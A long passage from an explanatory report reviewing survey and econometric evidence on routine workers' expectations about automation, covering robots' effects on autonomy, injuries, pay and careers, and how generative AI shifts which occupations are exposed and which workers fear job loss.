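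The average for standardised tasks was 3.21, just above the middle of the scale. The average for complex tasks was 0.54 points lower, somewhat below the middle, after adjustment for firm and manager characteristics. Managers also thought it slightly more important for a person to check the AI's output when the tasks were complex. The difference was only 0.15 points, partly because they already rated checking at 4.32 for standardised tasks.

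Complexity therefore gives people some protection, but how much a firm already uses AI matters too. Managers rated their willingness to replace the new hire 0.26 points higher for each additional type of AI application their firm used. Two additional types were associated with an increase about as large as the decrease caused by complexity. The link with AI use is a correlation, since Rost and Stephany did not assign AI tools at random.

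Complexity and experience do not seem to bring growth either. Most managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years, but 31.3 per cent of firms expected to hire fewer entry-level workers and only 5.5 per cent expected to hire more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase the hiring of experienced staff, but 24.9 per cent of managers expected a decrease and only 10.1 per cent an increase. These figures count firms, not jobs, so a few firms planning large changes could shift total hiring.

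The experiment also explains only part of the MIT pattern. The managers considered either standardised or complex tasks, not jobs that combined the two. Their reluctance to replace problem-solvers would protect a consultant as much as a coordinator who solves problems and also enters orders, so it can't explain why the coordinator would be more optimistic.

German tax firms are a better place to study routine staff, because they often employ clerks, assistants and licensed advisers together. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed 1,736 tax professionals between November 2024 and April 2025. They asked what share of the core activities in four tax occupations machines could do, then showed randomly chosen groups how their answers compared with estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute put the share at 100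 per cent for tax clerks, 80 per cent for certified tax assistants, 62 per cent for tax advisers and 57 per cent for auditors.

Nearly everyone had guessed too low: 99.3 per cent of respondents gave a figure below the institute's for tax clerks. Those who saw all four estimates raised their own by 13 points for clerks and 9 for advisers, on average. Brüll and colleagues then measured how this change in belief affected the firms' plans:

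| Outcome | Effect of the change in belief |
|---|---|
| Planned hiring and dismissals | No detectable change |
| Expected revenue growth | +1.6 points |
| Expected profit growth | +2.6 points |
| Expected wage growth | +0.3 points |

Employers who saw only their own guesses expected to dismiss an average of 23 per cent of all their staff, not just clerks, over three years. Seeing the institute's estimates had no detectable effect on that figure. The estimates did raise employers' expected growth in revenue per hour, by 7.3 points for clerks and 3.6 points for advisers. The law fixes the fees for many tax services, so a more productive firm mostly serves more clients instead of charging higher prices. Clerks were also scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for each unemployed clerk in 2023. Employers said in their own words that clients want personal explanations and confidentiality.

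This suggests that employers do not necessarily plan more dismissals when they learn how much of the work machines could do, at least where there are more clients to serve and few clerks to hire. It also gives workers less reason to hope for higher pay, since the expected rise in profit growth was almost nine times the expected rise in wage growth. Brüll and colleagues also found that firms already using AI regularly responded to the information by planning fewer dismissals but also less hiring. Someone in such a firm could reasonably feel secure while the occupation became harder to get into. The survey covered plans for only the next three years, mostly in small firms, and few other industries have both fixed fees and such a shortage of clerks.

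The firms also expected new tasks. The information made them 4.8 points more likely to think that writing instructions for AI systems would matter in their work, and 2.8 points more likely to think that checking quality would. It also raised the share planning further training by about 5 points, from 76 per cent. If clerks get these tasks, their jobs will involve more problem-solving, but the survey doesn't record who would do them.

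### Which tasks workers would hand over

The relief explanation assumes that workers want to give up their routine tasks and that machines will take only those tasks. Researchers at Stanford University tested the first assumption between January and May 2025 in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. They asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much they wanted an AI system to completely take over particular tasks from their own work, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, the workers had to consider whether they enjoyed the task and feared losing their job.

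The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks. Only 7.1 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2 per cent averaged 2 or less. When workers rated a task 3 or higher, they could choose reasons from a list. They chose freeing up time for high-value work in 69.4 per cent of these cases, and the task being repetitive in 46.6 per cent. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or that made them worry about their job (−0.22).

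These answers are the most direct evidence that people want relief, though the idea came from a list of reasons they were given. In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks had a rating above the midpoint. One worker in that field wanted AI to make the work less repetitive and tedious but insisted on "No content creation". The Stanford researchers included only computer tasks, so the results can't show whether a machine operator feels the same about loading parts.

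The researchers also asked AI experts to rate how well current systems could automate each task, and these ratings correlated only weakly with workers' wishes for automation (0.17). A worker who wants a task automated therefore has little more reason than others to expect a system that can do it.

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, raise a more serious problem for the relief explanation. They used a patent-based index to compare computer-based tasks that AI is likely to affect with those it is less likely to affect. The more exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and the freedom to decide how to do the work. The less exposed ones scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting people in person, building relationships and social connection. If AI takes over tasks like the exposed ones, it could solve the delivery problems itself and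 leave the coordinator with her order entry.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Only 202 workers gave ratings, covering 171 tasks. After checking that a language model's answers resembled the workers', the researchers used it to simulate ratings for the full set of 10,131 tasks. They treated differences as small as 0.1 points as meaningful. When they repeated the analysis with human ratings alone, the differences in happiness and freedom remained but the one in creativity did not. Their index counts tasks that AI could speed up as well as those it could take over, and a designer whose software produces quick first sketches may not feel she has lost anything.

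Even if Ranjit and colleagues are right about AI, the workers in the MIT survey may still have hoped that machines would take over their repetitive work, since the survey asked about automation of every kind. The finding about AI bears more on whether such hopes will come true. It also matters for pay, because in Autor and Thompson's theory workers gain when machines take their inexpert tasks and lose when machines take their expert ones. Enjoyable tasks are not always the expert ones, but an accounting clerk whose software learned to resolve discrepancies could end up in the position of an inventory clerk.

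### Whether employers should mix the two kinds of work

Armstrong and colleagues recommend that employers design jobs that combine routine tasks with frequent problem-solving, to keep workers engaged and perhaps more open to using technology for the routine part. The advice is sensible, but it goes further than their evidence, because nobody observed what happened when an employer added problem-solving to a routine job. Workers in such jobs now may have sought them out, or managers may have chosen them for their problem-solving skills.

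The kind of problem also matters. In the MIT regressions, workers who very often troubleshoot technology are slightly less optimistic than others, while those who need to learn how it works inside are more optimistic by 0.06 to 0.10 points on the five-point scale. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that troubleshooting may feel like an unwelcome interruption, whereas learning satisfies curiosity. The Ohio robot stopped often, which gave its operators plenty of problems to solve but did not make them like it. An employer who only asks workers to deal with a machine's failures might make them like it less. In New Hampshire, the workers could use what they had learned to move to better-paid jobs.

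Workers' openness to technology also mainly benefits the employer unless there is enough work afterwards. Ten coordinators who welcomed the order-entry software would still face the loss of three jobs if orders did not grow. In MIT Sloan's article, Thompson advises managers that a company can often deal with a shrinking but better-paid role by not replacing people who leave. He expects more trouble with morale and recruitment when automation makes a job less specialised and worse paid. An employer who follows the MIT advice would therefore have to keep the expert tasks in the job when it is automated, as well as adding them beforehand.

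Jobs that mix routine work with problem-solving could be most useful to people at the start of their careers. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop experienced workers if AI does the standardised tasks that juniors have traditionally learned from. A trainee who enters orders and also helps trace missing deliveries would be learning to solve problems before software took over the order entry.

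## Whether expectations match what automation has done to routine jobs

Economists' explanation of why routine workers fear automation assumes that these workers know machines could do much of their work. Most workers seem to judge this badly. Their expectations could still be right, since people can see what a new machine did to a colleague's pay or hours without knowing how many tasks it could take over. Researchers have measured what robots did to autonomy, injuries, pay and careers, so these expectations can be checked.

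### How well workers judge their own exposure

Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, surveyed 3,012 employed people in Germany in May and June 2022. Respondents picked their occupation from a list of more than 4,000 and guessed what percentage of its core tasks machines could do. The researchers compared the guesses with scores from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, which also produced the scores in the study of tax firms. Each score is the percentage of an occupation's core tasks that experts judge a computer or computer-controlled machine could already do without human help. Social workers score 0 per cent and administrative employees score 100 per cent.

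About two-thirds of respondents (67.5 per cent) guessed too low, 21.4 per cent guessed too high, and the rest came within five points. Guesses were only weakly correlated with the occupations' scores (0.2). The median guess was 30 for occupations that score 50 per cent or more, whose median score was 75, and 20 for the others, whose median score was 25.

The wording of the question should have pushed the guesses up. The researchers defined automatable tasks as ones that a machine could do "in the future" when they registered the experiment in *The substitutability potential of jobs and workers' labor-market expectations* (2022), but the scores describe what technology could do in 2019.

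Lergetporer and colleagues stress that the largest underestimates came from people in the most automatable occupations. This is not entirely a separate finding, because if people guess roughly the same number whatever their occupation, the largest underestimates have to occur where the scores are highest. Nobody can overestimate a score of 100, which also helps to explain the tax professionals' low guesses for clerks.

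### What changed when workers learned their scores

After the guesses, a randomly chosen group of respondents learned their occupation's score from one sentence and a chart. Everyone then estimated how many of their own core tasks a machine could do, and how likely they were, in the next two years, to take at least 120 hours of further training or to retrain for a different occupation. The table shows the average answers of people who did not see a score, and how much the answers changed, in percentage points, among people who did.

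| Answer | Score under 50%: not informed | Change if informed | Score of 50% or more: not informed | Change if informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own core tasks a machine could do | 23.0% | −2.4 | 30.3% | +12.9 |
| Likelihood of further training | 44.1% | −0.1 | 37.6% | +4.6 |
| Likelihood of retraining | 28.8% | +1.5 | 25.6% | +5.2 |

Workers in highly automatable occupations also became more worried about their future at work, by 0.16 standard deviations. Most of the increase came from worries that new technology would replace many of their tasks and that their job would not exist in a few years. This supports the premise that workers who see that their tasks are exposed expect worse outcomes. The effect is sizeable for a single sentence of information. By comparison, among office workers in the MIT survey who seldom solve problems, the gap in job security scores between routine and other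 workers is roughly 0.14 standard deviations of the answers. The two scales measure different things, but the loose comparison suggests that many routine workers would be noticeably more pessimistic if they knew their automatability scores.

Workers in highly automatable occupations are normally less likely to take further training. In the table, the information narrows this 6.5-point gap by 4.7 points. Lergetporer and colleagues report a reduction of 95.5 per cent, probably because they start from the smaller gap that remains after adjusting for workers' backgrounds.

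These are stated intentions, and nobody checked whether the respondents enrolled. The effects in highly automatable occupations remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, but the differences between those occupations and the rest do not. When Lergetporer and colleagues asked which occupation they would retrain for, people who had seen their score picked occupations about as automatable as those that other respondents picked. They may know as little about the automatability of other occupations as they knew about their own before seeing the score. Respondents also cited obstacles, with 45.4 per cent pointing to financial constraints and 45.0 per cent to a lack of support from their employer.

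### Too little fear or too much

In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 people in Germany and the United States in February and March 2019. Respondents were aged 18 to 55 and were working or looking for work. More than half in each country expected digital technologies to raise unemployment, and about 10 per cent expected them to lower it. A little over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned that they would lose their own job to automation within five years.

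Arntz and colleagues consider this too pessimistic. Most studies they cite find that automation leaves total employment unchanged or slightly higher. Estimates of the share of workers whom machines could largely replace in the next one or two decades are also well below a quarter.

People can underestimate how many of their tasks a machine could do and still overestimate their chance of losing the job, since growth can preserve jobs even when machines take over some of the tasks. The quarter of workers who are "somewhat concerned" may also be reasonable, since even a one-in-ten risk can justify some worry.

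The two studies do disagree on the share of workers highly exposed to automation, so whether workers are well informed depends on which experts they are compared with. Fewer than 10 per cent of the respondents in 2019 thought that machines could do 70 per cent or more of their tasks within ten years, which Arntz and colleagues regard as perfectly in line with expert estimates. But the German institute's scores are spread fairly evenly from 0 to 100, so roughly three in ten workers would score above 70.

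Arntz and colleagues also ran an experiment. One randomly chosen group read that new technology "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", with a study of robots in 17 countries as evidence. Their fear of rising unemployment fell by 0.15 standard deviations. Their fear for their own jobs fell slightly, but the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they were no more willing to train or change occupation. Another group read that robots had shifted employment from less qualified to more qualified workers. This had little effect, probably because almost 90 per cent of people already expected automation to affect social groups unequally.

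News about the whole economy therefore did little to change what people expected for themselves, but a single figure about their own occupation did change their expectations. In the United States, people's politics strongly predicted their fear for the economy, but their work better predicted their fear for their own job. People with routine-intensive jobs were more worried about becoming unemployed, especially Americans. So routine workers seem to sense that their kind of work is at risk, even if few could say how much of it is.

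### Fears for one's own job and for everyone else's

Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* shows the same split for AI. In a survey of more than 1,500 American workers, 42 per cent called AI a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, but only 24 per cent called it a threat to their own career. Slightly more saw AI as an opportunity for their own career (31 per cent) than for jobs in general (28 per cent).

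The answers can all be true at once, so they aren't necessarily wishful thinking. Suppose that AI will eliminate one job in ten. Everyone can then truthfully say that AI threatens jobs, and nine out of ten can truthfully add that it does not threaten theirs. Similarly, in another German result that Lergetporer and colleagues cite, 53.8 per cent of people think that structural change creates more losers than winners, but only 26.6 per cent see themselves as losers. Both groups could be right if most people neither win nor lose.

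Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle?*, analysed a Pew survey from December 2022 in which 71 per cent of employed Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next twenty years, but only 39.5 per cent expected a major impact on themselves. He argues that calling this gap optimism bias requires knowing each worker's true risk, which nobody has observed. Even workers who judged their own risk perfectly would show a gap if risks differ from person to person.

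Ford therefore looked at whether the gap changes with experience of AI. Among people who seldom used AI, those who expected it to have a major impact on workers generally were about 40 percentage points more likely than others to expect a major impact on themselves. Among people who used it several times a day or more, the figure was about 50 points. If people had a fixed habit of thinking themselves luckier than others, the figure should not change with use. If they used what they knew of AI's failings to reassure themselves, it should be lower among heavy users. Ford concludes that using AI makes it easier to imagine its effects on one's own work.

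The conclusion depends on heavy and light users being alike in every way that the data do not record. The survey took place weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so heavy use must mostly have meant other kinds of AI. A "major impact" can also be a good one. In Economic Innovation Group's survey, which asked about threats, people who did not use AI were 18 points more likely than users to fear for their own career. Users may expect bigger changes but worry less about them.

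### Whether anyone knows the true risk

Ford's objection also applies to the word "underestimate." Workers guess too low only if the scores are right, and the scores depend heavily on who produces them and how. In Antonazzo and colleagues' examples, the share of jobs at high risk fell by more than two-thirds once researchers let tasks vary within an occupation. The German scores also assume that people spend equal time on each of their core tasks, so an office worker would get a misleadingly low score if only two of their ten core tasks could be automated but those two filled most of the week.

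Exposure scores for generative AI are even less stable. Researchers often produce them by asking a language model to rate how exposed each task is. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave different models identical task descriptions. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between models, and agreement was as low as 57 per cent. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin writes that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent, depending on the model. When the researchers compared the scores with local employment, exposure predicted job losses under one model and job gains under another. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

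This weakens part of the German finding but leaves the rest standing. Suppose that the institute's experts were far too generous to machines and that every score should be half as high:

| Occupations | Median guess | Median score | Half the median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under 50% | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Score of 50% or more | 30% | 75% | 37.5% |

The general underestimate disappears. Workers in less automatable occupations now guess too high, and those in more automatable ones guess only slightly too low. But the guesses still differ much less across occupations than the scores do, so workers would still be poor at telling which occupations are exposed. Errors in the scores could explain this only if the institute ranked occupations badly, rather than just scoring them all too high. Ranking errors probably account for some of the weak correlation, but they are unlikely to account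 for most of it, because Lergetporer and colleagues cite research in which the same scores predicted which occupations would grow.

### Autonomy

Workers lose control over their jobs when a robot sets the pace, but may gain control when they direct the robot. Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev (2023), in *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination*, tested which happens more often. They combined European surveys of workers from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with records of industrial robots in 14 industries and 20 countries. Their autonomy index, which has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, covers whether workers can change the order of their tasks, their methods and their speed. They measured the increase in the number of robots per 10,000 workers over a four-year period ending shortly before each survey.

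Simply comparing industries could mislead. Managers might respond to a bad year by buying robots and also by supervising staff more closely, and the robots would then appear to have caused the loss of control. Nikolova and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how many robots an industry installs but has no other connection with how its workers feel. They chose robot growth in the same industry in all the other countries. The calculation has two steps:

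$$\hat R_{jct} = \pi_0 + \pi_1 \bar R_{j,-c,t} + \dots \qquad\qquad A_i = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 \hat R_{jct} + \dots$$

The equation on the left predicts robot growth $\hat R$ in industry $j$, country $c$ and year $t$ from its growth in the same industry elsewhere, $\bar R$. The equation on the right relates a worker's autonomy $A$ to the *predicted* growth. The dots stand for controls such as age, education and occupation. A bad year for Greek food companies has little influence on how many robots food companies install in the rest of Europe, so the prediction leaves it out, and $\alpha_1$ should reflect only the effect of robots.

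The method fails if something changes the same industry everywhere at once, such as a management style that spreads through Europe's food factories along with the robots. Nikolova and colleagues acknowledge this. Their main models adjust for country and year but not for industry, so part of the estimate may reflect lasting differences between car plants, which install many robots in every country, and building sites, which install few.

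They estimate that doubling robot growth lowers autonomy by about 1 per cent, or half a point on the index. They also calculate that autonomy in the food industry would fall by 7.5 per cent if it had as many robots as the car industry (629 per 10,000 workers instead of 74), and repeat this figure in a Brookings article for general readers, *Robots make your work less meaningful*. But 7.5 per cent is too high for their own model, which uses a transformation close to a logarithm, so each doubling has about the same effect. Going from 74 to 629 takes about three doublings, which implies a fall of 3 per cent at most.

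Only workers with repetitive tasks lose autonomy when workplaces adopt robots. People who work with computers, and so are more likely to direct the technology than to follow it, lose none. Contact with clients may also offset some of the loss, though the evidence is weak.

Nikolova and colleagues describe a hospital pharmacy where a drug-dispensing robot improved some jobs and narrowed others. Pharmacists got medicines faster and had more time to advise patients. Their assistants, who used to know where every drug belonged, now loaded the robot, which determined where each drug went. The robot often stalled, and only the technicians had permission to fix it, even when the assistants knew how. The technicians gained standing as a result, unlike the operators of the unreliable robot in Ohio.

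This partly matches what workers expect. In the MIT survey, routine workers who do not often solve problems are the least hopeful about autonomy. But more of them expect to gain control than to lose it, whereas the European results point to a loss. Timing may explain the mismatch. In the 2021 survey alone, robots were associated with more autonomy, possibly because workers had learned to benefit from them. The mix of respondents may also explain it, since 54 per cent of the 2021 sample had a degree, compared with roughly 30 per cent in earlier years.

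### Safety

Workers are right to expect robots to make factories safer. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used injury records that the US safety regulator collected from about 80,000 workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011, mostly in dangerous industries. There are no counts of robots by local area, so they estimated them from each area's past employment. For example, they assigned the robots that car makers installed across the country to local areas in proportion to the number of car workers each area had in 1990. As an instrument, they used the number of robots in the same industries in nine European countries.

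The table gives the yearly number of injuries per 100 full-time workers, and the effect of one standard deviation more exposure (1.34 robots per 1,000 workers):

| Injuries | Average | Effect of more robots |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded injuries | 7.13 | −1.17 |
| Those that led to days off, lighter duties or a transfer | 4.19 | −0.84 |
| Those that led to days off | 2.15 | +0.13 (indistinguishable from zero) |

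A one-standard-deviation increase in robots reduced injuries by 16 per cent, or 1.17 per 100 workers, but did not reduce the most serious injuries. The estimates suggest that most of the drop, about 0.97, was in injuries after which the worker stayed on in lighter duties or another job. The whole effect came from manufacturing, where injuries fell by 28 per cent, and there was no detectable change in transportation. Actual robot growth over those years was much smaller than a standard deviation, and it prevented about 0.33 injuries per 100 workers, or 5 per cent of the average.

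Because these are rates per worker, firms cannot lower them just by employing fewer people, but they can by cutting the most dangerous jobs. Gihleb and colleagues did find a smaller share of people in physically demanding occupations where there were more robots. Some of the gain may therefore have gone to people who moved to safer work, and some may only reflect people losing dangerous jobs. Drug- and alcohol-related deaths rose by about 10 per cent in areas with one standard deviation more robots, which a survey question about safety at work would not pick up.

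The injury pattern in warehouses with robots is nearly the reverse of the one in factories. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied Amazon's warehouses and separated severe injuries, such as broken bones and bad falls, from minor ones. Severe injuries were 40 per cent lower in warehouses with robots and minor ones 77 per cent higher, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, which attributes the increase to higher productivity targets and repetitive work at busy times.

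An earlier investigation, covered in Marketplace's *Amazon automation could be making some warehouse jobs more dangerous* (2020), found that serious injuries were over 50 per cent more common at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without between 2016 and 2019. This was a simple comparison, and the warehouses with robots may have differed in other ways, such as how busy they were.

A factory worker who expects automation to make work safer is probably right. A warehouse worker who expects the same may be right about broken bones but wrong about strains. The MIT survey's physical group includes both kinds of worker, and its members are no more hopeful about safety than office workers are, although the measured safety gains come from factories.

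### Pay and job security

Routine workers who do not often solve problems lean slightly towards expecting lower pay, and the evidence mostly supports them. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo estimate that groups of American workers who lost many tasks to automation fell well behind other groups in pay. Nikolova and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which robots raised the average hourly wage but lowered the wages of blue-collar workers, less educated workers and people with routine tasks. The task-based account predicts this pattern.

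Given the size of these losses, the workers' pessimism is mild. This may be partly because they compare their pay with what they earned before, while the American researchers compared groups with one another. A worker whose pay rose more slowly than other people's counts as losing ground in the estimates but may report no harm. For routine workers who solve problems, the closest evidence is Autor and Thompson's finding that accounting clerks' pay rose. This fits the group's optimism, but it covers only one occupation.

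Automation's effect on jobs varies by country, and workers' expectations vary with it to some extent. In the United States, according to studies that Nikolova and colleagues review, employment and wages fell considerably between 1990 and 2007 in areas with more robots. In Germany, robots displaced factory workers but new service jobs offset the losses, and in France the effect on employment was positive. In the MIT survey, Americans are the most pessimistic about job security, while German and French workers are fairly hopeful. Armstrong and colleagues attribute such differences to welfare states, but workers may simply have noticed what happened around them. Japan does not fit this explanation well, because robots raised employment there between 1978 and 2017 but Japanese workers are about evenly split.

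Workers may also misjudge which jobs are at risk. Nikolova and colleagues report that firms that adopt robots tend to take on more staff, while competitors that do not adopt them shrink. An assembler whose employer installs robots may therefore have a safer job than one at a rival firm without them. But a survey question about how new technology affects their jobs probably makes workers think of machines in their own workplace, so the assembler at the rival firm has little reason to report concern.

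It is too early to make the same check for generative AI, because *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) describes its employment findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

### Moving to other work

Routine workers who leave for other occupations move in different directions. Lergetporer and colleagues summarise research by the economist Guido Matias Cortes, who followed American workers over time and found that routine workers of high ability tended to move into non-routine cognitive jobs, and those of low ability into non-routine manual ones. Another study they cite describes a similar split between people who learn skills that complement machines and people who move to low-paid work that is difficult for machines.

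The MIT answers on upward mobility are consistent with this. Routine workers who often solve problems are more hopeful than those who do not, and solving problems often is plausibly a sign of the ability that Cortes measured. The level of optimism is harder to justify. Even in the least hopeful group, routine physical workers who do not often solve problems, more people expect automation to help their careers than to harm them. Workers usually move up through training, but in Germany only 27 per cent of those with the most routine tasks take part in it, compared with 41 per cent of those with fewer routine tasks.

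Many routine workers never have to change jobs. Gihleb and colleagues describe research on Germany by Wolfgang Dauth and others, who found that robots did not cause disruptive job losses. Factory workers in industries with many robots were even less likely to become unemployed if they retrained. Employment shifted from manufacturing to services mainly because young people entering the labour market took service jobs, not because factory workers changed occupation. German factory workers who felt secure were therefore mostly right. Any loss fell on younger people who would otherwise have taken factory jobs, and a survey that asks workers about their present job would not capture it.

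## How generative AI changes which workers expect to be affected

Industrial robots mostly took over repetitive manual tasks. Generative AI programs such as ChatGPT, which produce text, images or code on request, can do little of a warehouse picker's job but a good deal of a lawyer's or a programmer's. If workers have noticed this difference, those who expect to lose from automation should no longer be mainly people with routine jobs.

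### Why routine work no longer marks out the exposed jobs

Economists treated routine tasks as exposed to automation because, in 2003, a computer could do a task only if somebody could write down its rules. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, don't need such rules because developers train them on vast amounts of text. A model can draft a contract even though nobody has listed the steps. Exposure now depends less on whether people can state a task's rules and more on whether many written examples of it exist.

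Researchers usually measure this exposure with scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task counts as exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. An occupation's score combines its tasks and runs from 0 to 1. The table compares some scores from *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) with predictions economists made about computers in 2003. The match between occupations and types of task is approximate.

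| Type of task | Example | Prediction in 2003 | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine manual | Meat packers | Machines replace much of the labour | 0.00 |
| Non-routine manual | Construction and extraction jobs | Little effect | 0.07 on average |
| Routine cognitive | Office and administrative support | Machines replace much of the labour | Near the top of the scale |
| Non-routine cognitive | Computer and mathematical jobs | Machines make the labour more valuable | 0.74 on average |

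Exposure to automation used to depend on whether a task was routine, but exposure to language models depends on whether it is cognitive or manual. Repetitive manual work is therefore not exposed to language models, while skilled mental work is. Mathematicians, for example, have the maximum exposure score of 1. Office support work is exposed to both kinds of automation. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) found that occupations tended to be more exposed the more they relied on writing, reading comprehension, critical thinking and speaking, and that a short list of basic skills accounted for more than 70 per cent of the differences in exposure between occupations.

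Critical thinking is similar to complex problem-solving, so the workers who were most hopeful about automation in the January 2024 MIT survey may do some of the work that is now most exposed to generative AI.

A high score does not mean that a job will disappear. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that the scores do not measure whether anyone uses the technology or has lost a job. The older account also still holds for robots, which continue to take over repetitive manual tasks.

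### How likely workers think it is that AI will cost them their jobs

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 American workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They asked respondents for the probability that they would lose their job "due to generative AI in the next two years". The average answer was 20 per cent overall, 25 per cent among people who used generative AI at work, and 18 per cent among those who did not.

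The average for all workers is based on less data than the size of the survey suggests. The first wave did not include the question, and in the next four the researchers asked it only of people who used generative AI at work. Non-users answered it only in March 2026, in a wave of perhaps 4,000 people. That wave's questionnaire ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI. These people would probably have given low answers, so the average for the whole workforce may be a little under 20 per cent.

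The average of 20 per cent is also a poor guide to what the typical worker expects, because a minority of very high answers pulls it up. Fifty-three per cent of non-users and 40 per cent of users put the risk below 5 per cent, while 10 per cent of users thought they were more likely than not to lose their job. If ten workers answered 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent, their average would be 20 per cent, but seven of them would have put the risk at 10 per cent or less.

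This probably explains most of the apparent conflict with a survey by SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, which asked 20,262 workers about the next five years. SHRM analysed the 9,146 respondents in the 46 occupations with at least 100 respondents each. Of these, 39 per cent saw no chance that generative AI would eliminate their job, and a clear majority put the chance at 10 per cent or less. SHRM also asked a narrower question: how likely the employer was to eliminate the job because generative AI had "made the role obsolete". A coordinator who is dismissed when new software lets seven people do the work of ten has lost her job to AI, although the role still exists. She would count under Hartley and colleagues' wording, but perhaps not under SHRM's.

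Hartley and colleagues consider the 20 per cent remarkably high. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 per cent on average. If the risk were the same every year, that would be about 24 per cent over two years, leaving only about 4 percentage points for causes other than AI. However, the two figures come from different people answering different questions, and people often rate a particular danger higher when asked about it alone than when asked about it as part of a total.

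Workers in more exposed occupations gave an average of 21 per cent, against 16 per cent for those in less exposed ones. The difference is in the direction the exposure scores predict, but it is small compared with the spread of answers among users alone, which runs from near zero to near certainty.

### Which uses of AI go with more fear

Among AI users, ten more hours of use a week was associated with a risk estimate 3.2 points higher. Hartley and colleagues compared people in the same broad occupational group and of the same age, sex, race and education, so differences between broad occupations, such as programmers using AI more than lorry drivers, don't fully explain the link. They suggest that people learn what AI can do by watching it work.

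The median user spends five hours a week with AI, which at this rate adds 1.6 points to worry, yet users as a group are seven points more worried than non-users. Much of the difference must come from something other than hours, such as the jobs in which people use AI or the kind of employer that introduces it.

Hartley and colleagues then split users into those above and below the median level of fear and compared what the two groups used AI for. These are the tasks with the largest differences:

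| Task | Used by more fearful workers | Used by less fearful workers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% | +6.0 |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% | +4.7 |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% | +4.3 |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% | +4.2 |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% | +4.1 |
| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% | −1.3 |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% | −4.0 |
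| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% | −14.6 |

They think this depends on whether AI supports a worker's core work or does it. Someone who drafts emails with AI gets through their own work faster, while a programmer sees AI write working code, which is the job itself. This is plausible, but nobody asked respondents which tasks were central to their jobs, and for some people writing is the whole job. Among the occupations that use AI most for writing, secretaries and administrative assistants who had adopted AI put their risk at 27.7 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for lawyers. The groups are small (26 such secretaries and 69 lawyers), but the contrast fits Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise. Lawyers who hand over the drafting can still sell their legal judgement, while secretaries may have much less left to offer.

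Complex problem-solving was one of the 35 options respondents could tick. It is not among the tasks with the largest differences, so the more fearful workers picked it at most about 4 points more often than the others, or at most about 1 point less often. Using AI to solve problems was therefore not strongly associated with fear in either direction.

### White-collar workers fear AI more but feel safer

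In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. Among white-collar workers, 40.4 per cent thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 28.8 per cent of manual and service workers. Jacobs contrasts this with earlier technologies, which mostly put routine manual workers at risk.

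The Indian sample inflates the white-collar figure, but not by enough to explain the gap. In India, the online survey reached mostly urban, educated people. The sample is 84 per cent white-collar, against 65 to 71 per cent in the other three countries, and Indian respondents were more concerned about automation. If people outside the workforce are spread evenly across the four countries, Indians make up about 29 per cent of the white-collar workers and 15 per cent of the manual and service workers. Even if Indians were 20 points more likely than others to expect replacement, that would account for only about 3 points of the 12-point gap.

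SHRM found the same pattern by occupation. In five of its 46 occupations, the median worker put the chance of losing the job to generative AI at 20 per cent or more, and four of the five were computer and mathematical jobs. When SHRM asked about automation in general, seven occupations reached that level, five of them in computing and mathematics. The other two were financial analysts and building inspectors.

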